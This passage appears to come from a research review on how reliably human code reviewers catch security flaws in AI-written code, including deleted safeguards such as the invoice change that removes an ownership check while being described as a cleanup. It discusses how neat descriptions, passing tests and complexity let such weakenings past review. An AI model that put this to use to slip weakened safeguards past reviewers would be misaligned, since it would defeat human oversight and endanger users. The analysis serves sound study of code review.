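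But everyone with a checklist had also received the security instruction, so the experiment cannot show whether a checklist would help a reviewer who had not received it. If a checklist works mainly by reminding people to think about security, it would have added little here. The developers in the null-check experiment did not know what the researchers were testing, so a reminder could have helped them more.

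A checklist is also of limited use to a reviewer who answers its questions incorrectly. One participant with a checklist missed the MD5 flaw because they thought MD5 was a good choice. Others read the list only after finishing the review, or did not consider it at all. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 said it helped. Some said they had gone back to a line they had passed over because of a question on the list.

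The null result is also uncertain because, with about 40 reviewers in each group, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real gain or loss of ten or fifteen percentage points. Earlier experiments had mixed results, according to a summary by Braz and colleagues. In one, undergraduates who used a checklist found more issues with half as many false positives. Three others found no significant difference between checklists and unguided reading. *Less is More* did not measure whether checklists reduced false positives.

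### Experience and habit

In the 2013 experiment, more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more effective. In the vacation experiment, years of professional development had no significant effect once the analysis accounted for other factors. People who had reviewed code more often in the past year did better, and so did people who said they actively consider vulnerabilities when they write code.

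The effect of frequent reviewing did not recur in 2022. The effect of habitually considering vulnerabilities while coding did recur, but only for the password in the log. Even that result is uncertain, because participants answered the 2022 questionnaire after the researchers had revealed both flaws. Those who had just learned that they missed one may have described their habits more modestly.

Knowledge probably matters more for some flaws than for others. In the vacation experiment, people who found the SQL injection tended to know more about security by several measures, including whether they had taken a course. But neither courses nor familiarity with vulnerabilities had a significant effect when all the factors were analyzed together. The samples may have been too small to detect a modest benefit from training or seniority, but this evidence gives little reason to rely on a senior reviewer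 to catch what others miss.

### From planted flaws to deleted safeguards

The flaws were probably easier to find in the experiments than they would be at work, because the changes were short and, unlike the invoice change, self-contained, and reviewers had to scroll past all the code before they could continue. Every reviewer also received a flawed change, and people are more likely to miss what they're looking for when it is rare.

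The vacation experiment also excluded anyone who had not written at least one remark. This sensibly removed online volunteers who were not trying, but it also removed people who would approve a change without comment. The 65% and 21% therefore describe only reviewers who engaged with the code, and the experiment did not measure how many reviewers do so at work.

Other features of the study could have lowered the detection rates. The participants were volunteers who had never seen the code before, and their only reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. A reviewer who knows the system and would be held responsible for a leak may well try harder. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes increase attentiveness, though they add that some participants said they never consider vulnerabilities. On balance, the rates are probably higher than those in routine reviews, but it is hard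 to guess by how much.

Neither Zurich experiment gives a false-alarm rate, because no participant reviewed a harmless version of the code. The instruction may have made reviewers better at detecting missing checks, or quicker to object to anything that touched on security. The second explanation is plausible because reviewers in the 2013 experiment who made more correct reports also tended to make more false ones.

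A later study suggests that tests can narrow what people look for. In *Write, Read, or Fix?*, Fulton, Lewis and colleagues (2024) asked each of 112 Python programmers to write encryption code, read and comment on flawed code, or fix flawed code. The flawed code had five planted security vulnerabilities, none of which made the supplied tests fail. Those who fixed the code were especially likely to concentrate on making it run and pass the tests, and they identified a much narrower range of vulnerabilities than those who only read it. A reviewer who treats a successful CI run as the goal could also miss vulnerabilities that the tests don't catch.

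The largest gap is that neither Zurich experiment tested deleted checks. Both showed reviewers a new feature with a flaw in it, so they are only indirect evidence about deletions. A diff shows the deleted line, which may be a better cue than reviewers had for the missing range check. But it may be a weaker cue than they had for the SQL injection, where the visible line was itself wrong, because the line that a diff shows for a deleted ownership check looks correct.

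No published experiment seems to have shown some reviewers new code that lacks a safeguard and others a diff that deletes the same safeguard, then compared how often each group noticed. Eye-tracking research offers only a hint. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) concludes from three such studies that reviewers first look over all the changed lines and then concentrate on some of them. Reviewers would therefore probably look at the deleted check at least once, but nobody appears to have measured how often they return to it.

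## Experiments on developers who accept insecure code from an assistant

Like a reviewer, a developer who works with an AI assistant has to judge code they didn't write, and decide whether to keep, edit or discard it. Since 2022, several experiments have recorded these decisions in tasks where security mattered. The participants were writing code rather than reviewing it, but the experiments show how people treat AI-written code that works but is insecure, which the Zurich experiments did not test.

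### Two early experiments with different answers

Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people, most of them students, up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. Thirty-three, chosen at random, could use an assistant based on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. The other 14 worked without it, and everyone could search the web. The results cover five tasks.

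| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number as text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The C task is less of an exception than it looks, because an answer could count as secure without working. None of the seven assisted answers that counted as secure did what the task required.

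The function in the folder task comes closest to a safeguard. One participant asked the assistant for a function that refuses files outside the folder `/safedir`, and it returned one that checked only whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../secrets` passes this check but leads outside the folder. The participant accepted the function. A reviewer would see a check in the right place with the right purpose, and would have to think of such a path to know that the check fails.

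The evidence for harm is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The assisted code was "significantly less secure" according to the abstract, but the analysis that pools all the tasks and accounts for participants' backgrounds gives p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so one person's answer changes that group's percentages by seven points. The share of that group whose database code allowed SQL injection is also inconsistent in the paper, at 7% in the text and 21% in a table. The assisted group's share was 36%, and the difference is statistically significant only if the 7% figure is correct.

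Perry and colleagues also asked participants to rate how secure their answers were, and the assisted group's average rating was higher than the unassisted group's on every task. Within the assisted group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more. On the folder task, their average trust rating was 4.0, compared with 1.5 among those with secure answers, though there were only four people with secure answers. Trust may not have caused the mistakes, since people who know more about security have better reasons to be wary. Participants had substantially edited the assistant's output in 87% of the secure answers.

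Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of them received suggestions from another Codex model as they typed. The researchers then read the code and counted its flaws. They tested whether the assisted group's rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the other group's, a margin they borrowed from medical trials. The data supported this limit for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but the result narrowly missed significance for functions that also passed their tests (p = 0.06). In both comparisons, the assisted group had fewer severe flaws per line.

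### Why the results differ

Differences between the participants explain little of the disagreement, because both samples were mostly students. Differences between the tasks probably explain more. Perry and colleagues asked people to choose a cipher or a source of randomness, where one bad choice makes the answer insecure, and the assistant often made that choice. Sandoval and colleagues studied C code, where most of the flaws were memory-handling mistakes that students readily made without help. They traced 36% of the assisted group's flaws to the assistant's suggestions and 63% to the students, who had written 60% of the code, so the assistant's code had flaws at about the same rate as the students' code.

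The comparison also depends on how flaws are counted. Perry and colleagues graded each answer as a whole, whereas Sandoval and colleagues divided flaws by lines of code. If flaws are divided by compiled functions instead, the assisted group did slightly worse, with 2.21 severe flaws per function against 2.09 for the unassisted group. The assisted group also completed more functions that compiled (204 against 139), so a reviewer who had to read all of them would face 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 for the unassisted group.

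Both experiments are out of date as measurements of AI systems. Some of Perry's participants struggled to get the assistant to write C at all, because it kept answering in JavaScript or Go. The findings about how people used the suggestions may be less outdated, but that needs testing with better assistants.

### Newer assistants

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment. The researchers hired 159 developers through a freelancing site to write the registration, login and link-list functions of a small web application, and told them all to pay attention to security. A third used no AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third the paid version. Each working solution earned a point for each of five flaws it avoided.

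The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.077), though they point towards a benefit from AI rather than harm.

| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting | 79% | 85% | 66% |
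| Cross-site request forgery | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Missing input validation | 83% | 90% | 78% |

Developers with Gemini stored passwords securely more often. They may also have avoided SQL injection more often, but the injection figures come from only 10, 3 and 7 people. Gemini made almost no difference to request forgery or missing input validation, which remained in most solutions. Reviewers in the vacation experiment were also good at spotting SQL injection and bad at spotting an unchecked number. If assistants mainly remove the flaws that reviewers recognize, the flaws left for review will be harder to spot on average.

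Among these developers, those with one standard deviation more programming experience had 23% higher odds of avoiding a flaw according to the paper's table, or 43% higher according to its text. Prior security experience had no measurable benefit. Several experienced participants said they had checked Gemini's output against what they knew, but the researchers saw only the submitted code and could not verify this.

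Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, observed 44 professional developers, who each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and another without it. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the other was to let a program read a Gmail account with the user's permission. The researchers told all the developers that security would be evaluated.

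Nobody produced a fully secure solution to either task, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, every program failed to check that the name on the server's certificate, which proves the server's identity, matched the intended server. Without that check, an attacker with a valid certificate for some other site can intercept the traffic. Because no solution in either condition was fully secure, the overall measure could not have shown that Copilot made the code less secure.

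Copilot helped more people produce a working program in the Gmail task, where 20 of 22 succeeded with it, compared with 10 of 22 without it. All of these working programs were insecure, and a program that runs is much more likely to reach a reviewer than one that doesn't.

The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues reported did not clearly recur. With and without Copilot, about 70% of the solutions came from people who believed they had solved the task securely. Fewer people recognized that their code was insecure when they had used Copilot (3 of 44, against 8 of 44), but the difference was not statistically significant. People often misjudged the security of their code, and Copilot may have had no effect on this.

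Two of the 44 participants deliberately brought up security with Copilot. One asked it to review the finished Gmail code, received several recommendations and ended the task without acting on them. The researchers later asked Copilot to improve the code from 38 saved sessions according to security best practices. It corrected 13 of 14 outdated or unspecified encryption settings, but added the missing name check in only 42% of cases. For the Gmail task, it did not mention three of the missing protections.

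### Warnings and instructions

People can also accept insecure code after a warning. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) asked 76 freelancers to write code for storing passwords. Most worked with an assistant the researchers had rigged to suggest MD5, the outdated algorithm from the *Less is More* review experiment. Of those warned about the assistant's recommendation, 32% still accepted an insecure suggestion. They mistakenly thought it was secure, and often said they were confident in their choice.

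An instruction given before the work starts seems to have more effect. In *The AI tool can’t make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026), 80 freelancers also wrote code to store passwords. Those told to store passwords securely scored higher on security, and telling them to use AI as well did not weaken the effect. People who received both instructions scored higher than people who used no AI. Participants often doubted the assistant's security advice but pasted its code anyway, so a stated doubt is poor evidence that someone checked the code.

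### How often generated code fails a security test

Experiments with people take so long that the models in them are usually out of date by publication. Tests of models alone are more current. Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws, runs a well-known one. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* covers 11 new models on 80 programming tasks. The test gives a model a choice between a secure and an insecure way to write the code, according to Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). The prompts do not mention security, and nobody corrects the output.

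Both the overall average and the results for new models show modest progress on Veracode's test. Veracode reports a 44% failure rate, almost the same as the 45% it reported in 2025. According to the company's announcement, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the underlying average covers more than 100 models since the programme began, and a cumulative average moves slowly even if new models improve. The results for the 11 new models are a better guide to recent progress. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, failed 32% of the tasks and the worst failed 50%, while six of the 11 failed between 47% and 50%.

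Veracode has a commercial interest in a high failure rate, but an academic test with different materials gives similar results. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) tested four Claude models on 26 prompts chosen to invite common weaknesses, then ran two automatic scanners on the Python code. The share of first drafts with at least one finding ranged from 46% for Opus 4.8 to 69% for Haiku 4.5. When the models tried to repair their code, 15% to 22% of the repairs introduced a new kind of finding. Scanners can flag code that isn't vulnerable, and they also miss some vulnerabilities.

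Neither figure is an estimate of w, the term in the formula for missed weakenings that stands for the share of pull requests that weaken a safeguard. Both tests include only security-relevant tasks, while many ordinary changes touch nothing sensitive. They also measure flaws in new code, and a model that often omits a needed check might rarely delete an existing one.

### From author to reviewer

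The acceptance rates in these experiments describe developers writing code, and they cannot show whether reviewers would miss insecure code more or less often. Reviewers could do better because their job is to object and they have not invested time in getting the code to run, while a developer with a task to finish may accept a suggestion because it works. Reviewers could also do worse because they see only the result and its description, while the developer knows what the assistant was asked for and which alternatives were tried.

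Gaps in knowledge should affect reviewers about as much as they affect authors. Someone who believes that MD5 is a sound choice will accept it when writing code and approve it when reviewing, and may do both even after a warning. There is direct evidence that an explicit security instruction helps in both roles, since it helped authors using AI assistants and the reviewers in *Less is More*. Authors and reviewers also both seem to neglect checks that ordinary use never exercises.

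The findings on confidence are less likely to apply to reviewers, because the developers in these studies rated their own work, which people may judge kindly for reasons unrelated to AI. Experiments on reviewers are needed to show whether they become less careful when they know that an AI wrote the code, or when it comes with a persuasive explanation. Like the Zurich experiments, these studies did not test deletions.

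*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and observed them coding. None included security requirements in their first prompt to an assistant, not even those who had just described the relevant vulnerability to the interviewer. The study concludes that security thinking is moving from writing code to reviewing it. If that holds more widely, reviewers will more often be the first to consider the security of a change.

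Someone who asks a coding agent for a whole change and reads it before submitting it is acting as a reviewer, so the experiments may describe that person better than the colleague who later reviews the pull request. Two reviewers should catch more problems than one, but only if they tend to miss different things. The second review adds very little if, for example, neither person considers that a user might enter a negative number.

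## Whether reviewers are less careful with AI-written code

A common worry is that reviewers approve AI-written code without checking it carefully. The code looks tidy and usually runs, and in the classic experiments on automation bias, people often followed a computer's instructions without checking them. If reviewers treat coding agents the same way, they are more likely to miss a weakened safeguard in an AI system's change than in a colleague's.

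It's hard to tell from records of real reviews whether reviewers are less careful with AI-written code, because AI-written and human-written changes may also differ in size, purpose and quality. An experiment can keep the code the same and vary only the label that tells reviewers whether a person or an AI wrote it. Any difference in how they review the code must then come from how they respond to the label.

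### The same code under different labels

In an experiment reported in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to review a change that included a proposed revision. A proposed revision is an edit suggested in response to a reviewer's comment, and on GitHub a reviewer can accept it with a single action. Some developers saw a label saying that a person had written the revision, and others saw one saying that an AI had. The code was either simple or complex, and the revision was either correct or incorrect.

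Singh and colleagues found no statistical evidence that the label affected the developers' decisions. The developers accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex, but there was no statistical evidence that this effect depended on the label.

This result is evidence against a strong tendency to be more lenient with AI-written revisions, but the study could have missed a weak one. If half of the developers saw each label and about half of them accepted the revision, a real gap of ten percentage points would have had only an even chance of being statistically significant. The study could just as easily have missed a small tendency to be stricter with AI.

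The task also comes late in a review, after someone has raised a concern. In the invoice example, the reviewer would have asked for the ownership check back, and the author would have offered an edit that restores it but compares the wrong two values. A reviewer who accepted that edit would have noticed the missing check but still approved a broken one. Reviewers may be more alert at that stage than when they first open a pull request described as a tidy-up.

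### What longer looking means

Two reviewers can reach the same decision after reading very different amounts of the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, so people had written all of it. In half of the files each participant saw, the researchers highlighted one or two passages, attributed them to an invented chatbot called CodeForgeAI, and showed the prompt that had supposedly produced each one. Every passage carried the label for some participants and not for others.

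Participants spent longer looking at code with the label. The difference was negligible for short, simple passages and grew with complexity. For a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to read, the label added about five seconds, or 33%. For a 25-line passage it added about 15 seconds, or 60%.

The label did not change how far participants' eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest close reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that labelled code received more time but not a more thorough review. That conclusion may be too strict, because someone who reads a passage twice in the same way makes jumps of the same length both times but could well find something on the second reading. Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults, although people probably also look longer at a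 fault once they have found it.

The experiment could have helped settle this, because the researchers planted faults in all four files, including faults in checks in three of them. But they told participants that they would not assess their performance, and they did not score which faults each participant found. The files also contained only new code, so nobody had to judge a deletion.

Some of the extra time may have had little to do with suspicion of AI. The highlighting drew attention to the labelled passages, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Seven of them treated it at least partly as a specification and checked the code against it. This is a sensible way to catch a chatbot's misunderstandings, but it would not help with the invoice change, because a prompt to remove a duplicate ownership check would match the diff.

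Afterwards, 20 participants said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. One said, "Pretty soon, I just decided that it's all code." The other 12 said they had looked for different things, depending on how much they trusted AI. Those who trusted it less concentrated on logic errors, while those who trusted it more expected the logic to be sound and looked at style and consistency. A test manager in the more trusting group expected people to make more logic errors than AI. A reviewer with that expectation might spend longer on an AI-written change and still be less likely to ask whether the phone app needs the ownership check.

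Reviewers can be lenient towards people as well. One participant said that strangely complex code from a human probably had a reason behind it, whereas the same code from an AI just looked strange. Some participants said they review pull requests from familiar or senior colleagues less thoroughly. Reviewers could therefore accept a bad deletion from a trusted colleague that they would question if an AI had written it.

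### Earlier label experiments

In a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues, 37 students reviewed pull requests labelled as written by a man, a woman or a machine, while the researchers recorded their eye movements and brain activity. According to the summary in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), students accepted machine-labelled pull requests less often, but the association was small. The "machine" was an automated repair tool, which students in 2020 may have regarded quite differently from today's coding agents.

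The other 2020 experiment, by Bertram and colleagues, also tracked reviewers' eyes. According to Khojah and colleagues, labelling a patch as machine-generated led reviewers to shift their gaze from the code to the tests. They may have wanted stronger evidence, or they may have relied on the tests instead of reading the code.

Tang and colleagues (2024) studied 28 students as they checked and repaired code from GitHub Copilot. Students who knew that a language model had written the code searched it more and moved their eyes more often between the code and its comments. Rahman and colleagues report that these students also performed better on some measures. This is some evidence that labeling code as AI-written can improve detection. However, repairing code is a different task from approving it, and the Copilot of 2024 made different mistakes from current models.

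Only Huang and Singh measured acceptance, and neither found that reviewers were easier on code with a machine or AI label.

### What reviewers say they do

*Plausible Is Not Enough* also reports a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, 78% of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Rahman and colleagues asked each person the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests so they could compare that person's two sets of answers.

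Most respondents (64.9%) said they trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, while 24.3% trust both equally and 10.9% trust AI-written ones more. Before inspecting the code, 52.7% reported high or very high trust in the correctness of a human-written pull request, compared with 15.5% for an AI-written one. Neither development experience nor review experience predicted how much a respondent's trust in the two differed.

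One question is about a reviewer who cannot verify part of a change in the time available, though that part is probably correct. The invoice reviewer is in almost exactly this position.

| Usual response | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Approve and record the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| Ask another reviewer | 11.0% | 16.5% |
| Block until someone resolves the doubt | 19.4% | 43.9% |

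The remaining respondents said their response varies. The share who would block a change more than doubled when it was AI-written, but many of these respondents would have asked for evidence if a person had written it, and that also delays the merge. The share who would approve despite the doubt fell from about one in five to one in eighteen, which matters more for safeguards.

Respondents also described different standards for approving human-written and AI-written changes. For human-written changes, 41.0% said they are most often convinced by tests covering the risky behaviour, and 28.5% by their own reasoning through the critical cases. For AI-written changes, the figures were 23.8% and 55.2%. If reviewers do reason through the critical cases, it should help them catch weakened safeguards, since tests often leave out the requests that a safeguard refuses.

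Their answers about how they check complicated logic fit this less well. Fewer respondents said they trace AI-written code in their heads (46.2%, against 56.4% for human-written code), although this is one of the main ways to reason through critical cases. More said they run or inspect tests (65.0% against 52.1%) or rewrite part of the logic themselves (20.5% against 11.1%). The average number of methods was almost the same for both kinds of code, at about three, so respondents described checking AI-written code differently rather than more.

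### How a change is presented may matter more than who wrote it

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports further answers from the same survey. Respondents rated how likely they were to accept eight kinds of change without asking for more explanation, assuming the change had passed CI. The table shows the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for six of them.

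| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Refactoring with no change in behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance improvement | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Complex new feature | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Authentication or security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

Willingness fell most for refactoring, by 32.6 percentage points. This distrust is justified, because the change that deleted the ownership check was also described as "no change in behaviour", and CI is poorly suited to testing that claim. For security-sensitive code, willingness had little room to fall because few respondents would accept even a colleague's change without more explanation.

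The survey told respondents what kind of change it was, but a reviewer at work has to decide that, often starting from the title and description. The invoice change could be read as a low-risk cleanup, a refactoring or a change to security-sensitive code. The survey suggests that about 74% of reviewers would be willing to accept it without more explanation if they took it for an AI-written cleanup, but only about 5% if they recognized it as a security change. That difference is far larger than any between human and AI authorship in the table.

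The authorship gaps may also be too large. The question about AI-written changes always came after the one about human-written changes, and it asked specifically about additional *human* explanation. Rahman and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as upper bounds on the effect of authorship alone.

### Why distrust may not lead to detection

If people acted as the survey respondents describe, they should reject many more AI-written changes than human-written ones, but Singh's experiment found no such difference. Rahman and colleagues suggest that the two studies measured different things. A label experiment tests how people respond to one piece of information in one task, whereas survey respondents could also consider who had prompted the AI, whether the tests were credible and who would maintain the code.

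That explanation is reasonable, but people may also overstate how careful they are. Many of Khojah's participants said they had reviewed the labelled code more thoroughly, but eye tracking showed that they spent more time on it without reading it more closely. About half of the survey respondents chose an option saying they apply "stricter scrutiny" to AI-written code, but the question about human-written code had no matching option. Freelancers in the password study by Yardim and colleagues also often pasted in an assistant's code despite doubting its security advice.

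Even if the survey answers are accurate, distrust mostly affects what reviewers do once they have a doubt. Suppose that 30% of reviewers notice the deleted ownership check and have a doubt they cannot settle, and the other 70% see nothing wrong and approve. If everyone with a doubt holds up the merge except those who would "approve and record the doubt", the survey's percentages imply that about 24% of reviewers would hold up a human-written change and 28% an AI-written one. Raising the share who notice to 50% would have a larger effect, since about 40% would then hold up the change even with the more lenient habits that respondents reported for human-written code.

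In signal detection terms, much of what respondents describe is a shift in criterion. Distrust would improve sensitivity only if it led reviewers to look in places they would otherwise skip, and the problems that make respondents stop a review suggest that this may not happen automatically. Missing or weak tests stopped about 47% of respondents for both kinds of code, and logic they could not follow with confidence stopped about 45%. Unclear ownership differed most, stopping 29.3% for AI-written changes and 14.6% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership is a good reason to ask who will maintain the code, but it does not help a reviewer find which callers lack a check.

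Distrust also seems to change what people do. Respondents ranked running the code or trying it out as a higher priority for AI-written changes, and many told Rahman and colleagues that they now check tests, edge cases and business logic more actively. These checks could reveal a weakened safeguard, provided the reviewer tries a request that the safeguard should refuse.

### Trusting AI, checking less and relying on tests

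The term "automation bias" often covers several different habits. Reviewers may trust an AI system more than a person, check less thoroughly when they have a lot to review, or rely on passing tests instead of reading the code. A team that wants reviewers to catch more weakened safeguards needs to know which of these is happening, because a warning that AI makes mistakes addresses only misplaced trust in AI.

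There is little evidence that reviewers generally trust AI more than people. Most survey respondents reported the opposite, the label did not detectably change decisions in Singh's experiment, and Khojah's participants spent more time on labelled code. But about one respondent in nine reported higher trust in AI-written pull requests, and where one approval is enough to merge, a single trusting reviewer can let a weakened safeguard through.

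Reviewers may also trust an AI-written change because they trust the colleague who submitted it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 57.5% of respondents said they consider the expertise of the person who prompted the AI when judging such changes, while only 32.3% said they consider the reputation of the AI tool. An expert colleague's name could reassure a reviewer even if the colleague barely read the code. An experiment that shows only "human" or "AI" as the author would not measure this effect.

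There is better evidence that reviewers make more mistakes when the work is demanding. In Singh's experiment, which measured reviewers' decisions, greater complexity made them more likely to accept incorrect code, which is the error that matters for safeguards. Singh and colleagues had predicted this because they expected complexity to add to mental load and uncertainty, making reviewers rely more on the suggestion in front of them. But reviewers may have checked just as hard and found the errors more difficult to see. More time or a smaller workload might help with the first problem, whereas reviewers might need simpler code or better tools for the second.

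If AI-written changes are more complex, reviewers could miss more problems in them even when they are as careful as they are with human-written code. In the survey, 158 people said AI-written pull requests are harder to approve and gave reasons. Of these, 43 mentioned unnecessary complexity, duplication or poor maintainability, and 42 mentioned the size or volume of the changes. The two deleted lines in the invoice change are simple to read by themselves, but the same deletion would be much easier to miss in the middle of a long, complicated restructuring.

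The number of changes can also add to reviewers' load, but Singh's experiment did not vary it. Rahman and colleagues found that 57.7% of respondents had seen a moderate or significant increase in pull requests needing review since AI-written ones became common. They also cite repository studies that found many AI-written pull requests receive no review, a problem that more careful reviewing cannot solve.

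The evidence is mixed on how much reviewers rely on tests. In the survey, only 15.0% said they verify complicated AI-written logic by trusting the output if the tests pass, and respondents accepted tests as sufficient evidence less often for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. Yet 66.5% said they require passing CI or tests before reviewing an AI-written change. This saves time on plainly broken code, but it may also give the reviewer a favourable first impression of a change that deletes an untested safeguard. In Bertram's experiment, gaze shifted from code to tests, which also hints that tests can take attention away from code. Similarly, one of Khojah's participants said they would glance at the code for anything "absolutely stupid" and otherwise depend on the test cases.

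None of these studies compared how reviewers judged the same faulty change with and without a passing test result. That comparison would show whether passing tests make reviewers less careful. Repeating it with the change labelled as human-written and as AI-written would show whether the effect is stronger for AI-written code.

Passing automated tests is a poor substitute for human review. LeadDev's *AI generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the maintainers of software projects reviewed patches without knowing who had written them. Depending on the model, they would have rejected between half and two-thirds of the AI-written patches that had passed the tests, compared with 32% of the human-written patches, all of which had also passed. Maintainers can reject a patch for reasons unrelated to security,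 so these figures do not measure how many of the patches were dangerous. But because the review was blind, the higher rejection rate for AI-written patches suggests that some of the distrust in the survey reflects real differences in quality.

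## Whether a convincing explanation makes reviewers accept a bad change

Reviewers who distrust AI-written code may still accept a deleted check if the description gives a good reason for it. A direct test would show reviewers the same weakened safeguard with a convincing rationale, a poor one or none. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest experiments varied the comments on AI-written checks, or the explanations accompanying AI advice on unrelated subjects, such as news headlines and mazes.

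### Judging a check that an AI wrote

An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, studied assertions about what a function returns. For example, if a function finds the elements two lists have in common, an assertion might require that every returned element appears in both lists and that none appears twice. The ownership check in the invoice application works similarly, stopping the download if a condition about the user is false. A person judging either kind of check has to imagine cases that rarely occur in ordinary use.

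The experiment had 86 Python programmers, about two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer saw a series of short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an assertion written by a language model, and decided whether the assertion was correct. Half of the assertions were incorrect.

Participants accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. For the function that compares two lists, 92% recognized that the correct assertion was correct, but only 10% recognized that the incorrect one was wrong. Programming experience did not predict accuracy.

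Because the experiment included correct assertions, it gives a false-alarm rate, which the Zurich experiments could not. If rejecting an assertion counts as an objection, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate about 26%. That implies a sensitivity of about 0.6, far below the 1.64 of the hypothetical reviewer in the earlier examples, so these programmers had trouble telling good assertions from bad ones. The implied criterion of about 0.3 means they also leaned towards accepting assertions.

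People who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that detecting errors takes effort. But people may have spent some of the extra time after detecting the error. In a follow-up study, ten developers who talked through their reasoning mostly worked out a counterexample to confirm a suspicion they already had.

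The experiment's incorrect assertions stop the program when nothing is wrong, whereas a weakened safeguard lets something harmful through. Participants' ratings of completeness, meaning how fully an assertion captures the function's behaviour, are closer to the problem of weakened safeguards. For example, one assertion in the paper tests the result only when the function returns "true", so it would miss a wrong "false". For correct assertions, the ratings rose with the number of bugs an assertion could catch, with a correlation of only 0.18. Kaufman and colleagues take this as a sign that programmers can tell stronger assertions from weaker ones, but a correlation that low leaves room for many mistakes.

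### Comments that leave something out

Kaufman and colleagues had designed the experiment to test whether comments help. Some assertions had no comment, and others had one of four kinds:

- an exact comment, which matched the assertion
- an over-specified comment, which added a condition that the assertion did not contain
- an under-specified comment, which left out a condition that the assertion did contain
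- an incorrect comment, which did both.

Comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exact. Participants took about 94 seconds without a comment and 115 with an exact one, so they apparently read the comments.

Under-specified comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with exact ones (p = 0.037). Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with no comment, although the paper calls this comparison anecdotal. Participants were still more confident with an under-specified comment than with none (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5).

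The paper's abstract attributes this loss to "low-quality explanations" in general, but the results report it only for comments that left something out. The difference might arise because a careful reader can notice when a comment contradicts the code, while an omission creates no such mismatch. It could also be chance, since the p-value is close to the usual threshold and the analysis didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

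If the effect is real, it applies rather well to the invoice change, whose description contains nothing false about the web page but leaves out the phone app.

The comments in the experiment described what an assertion tests but gave no argument that it was safe. Their effect was also no different for correct and incorrect assertions, so there is no sign that they made people more likely to accept bad ones in particular. A description like "the second check is redundant" gives reviewers a reason to approve the change, and might well have a different effect.

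### Comments and the willingness to use code

Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments make programmers more willing to use AI-written code. Their 173 participants first tried to solve a short JavaScript problem on their own. They then received a solution from ChatGPT, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured how similar each person's final code was to the AI's, ignoring comments.

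Participants who received comments ended up with code about a third of a standard deviation closer to the AI's version. Expertise made no significant difference, and neither did stated trust in AI code generators or fear of them. The result for trust and fear is another reason to doubt that the distrust reviewers report in surveys predicts their behavior well.

The experiment shows that comments make code more acceptable, but because all the AI's solutions were correct, it cannot show whether comments make flawed code more acceptable too. Li and colleagues suggest that novices may use comments to understand the code, while experts may take them as a sign of quality. If experts do, a well-written description could reassure them about a bad change, since an AI system can describe a bad change as neatly as a good one.

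### False headlines with reasons attached

Experiments outside programming have tested the effect of wrong explanations more directly, but they are indirect evidence about code review because the tasks are different and most participants were not programmers.

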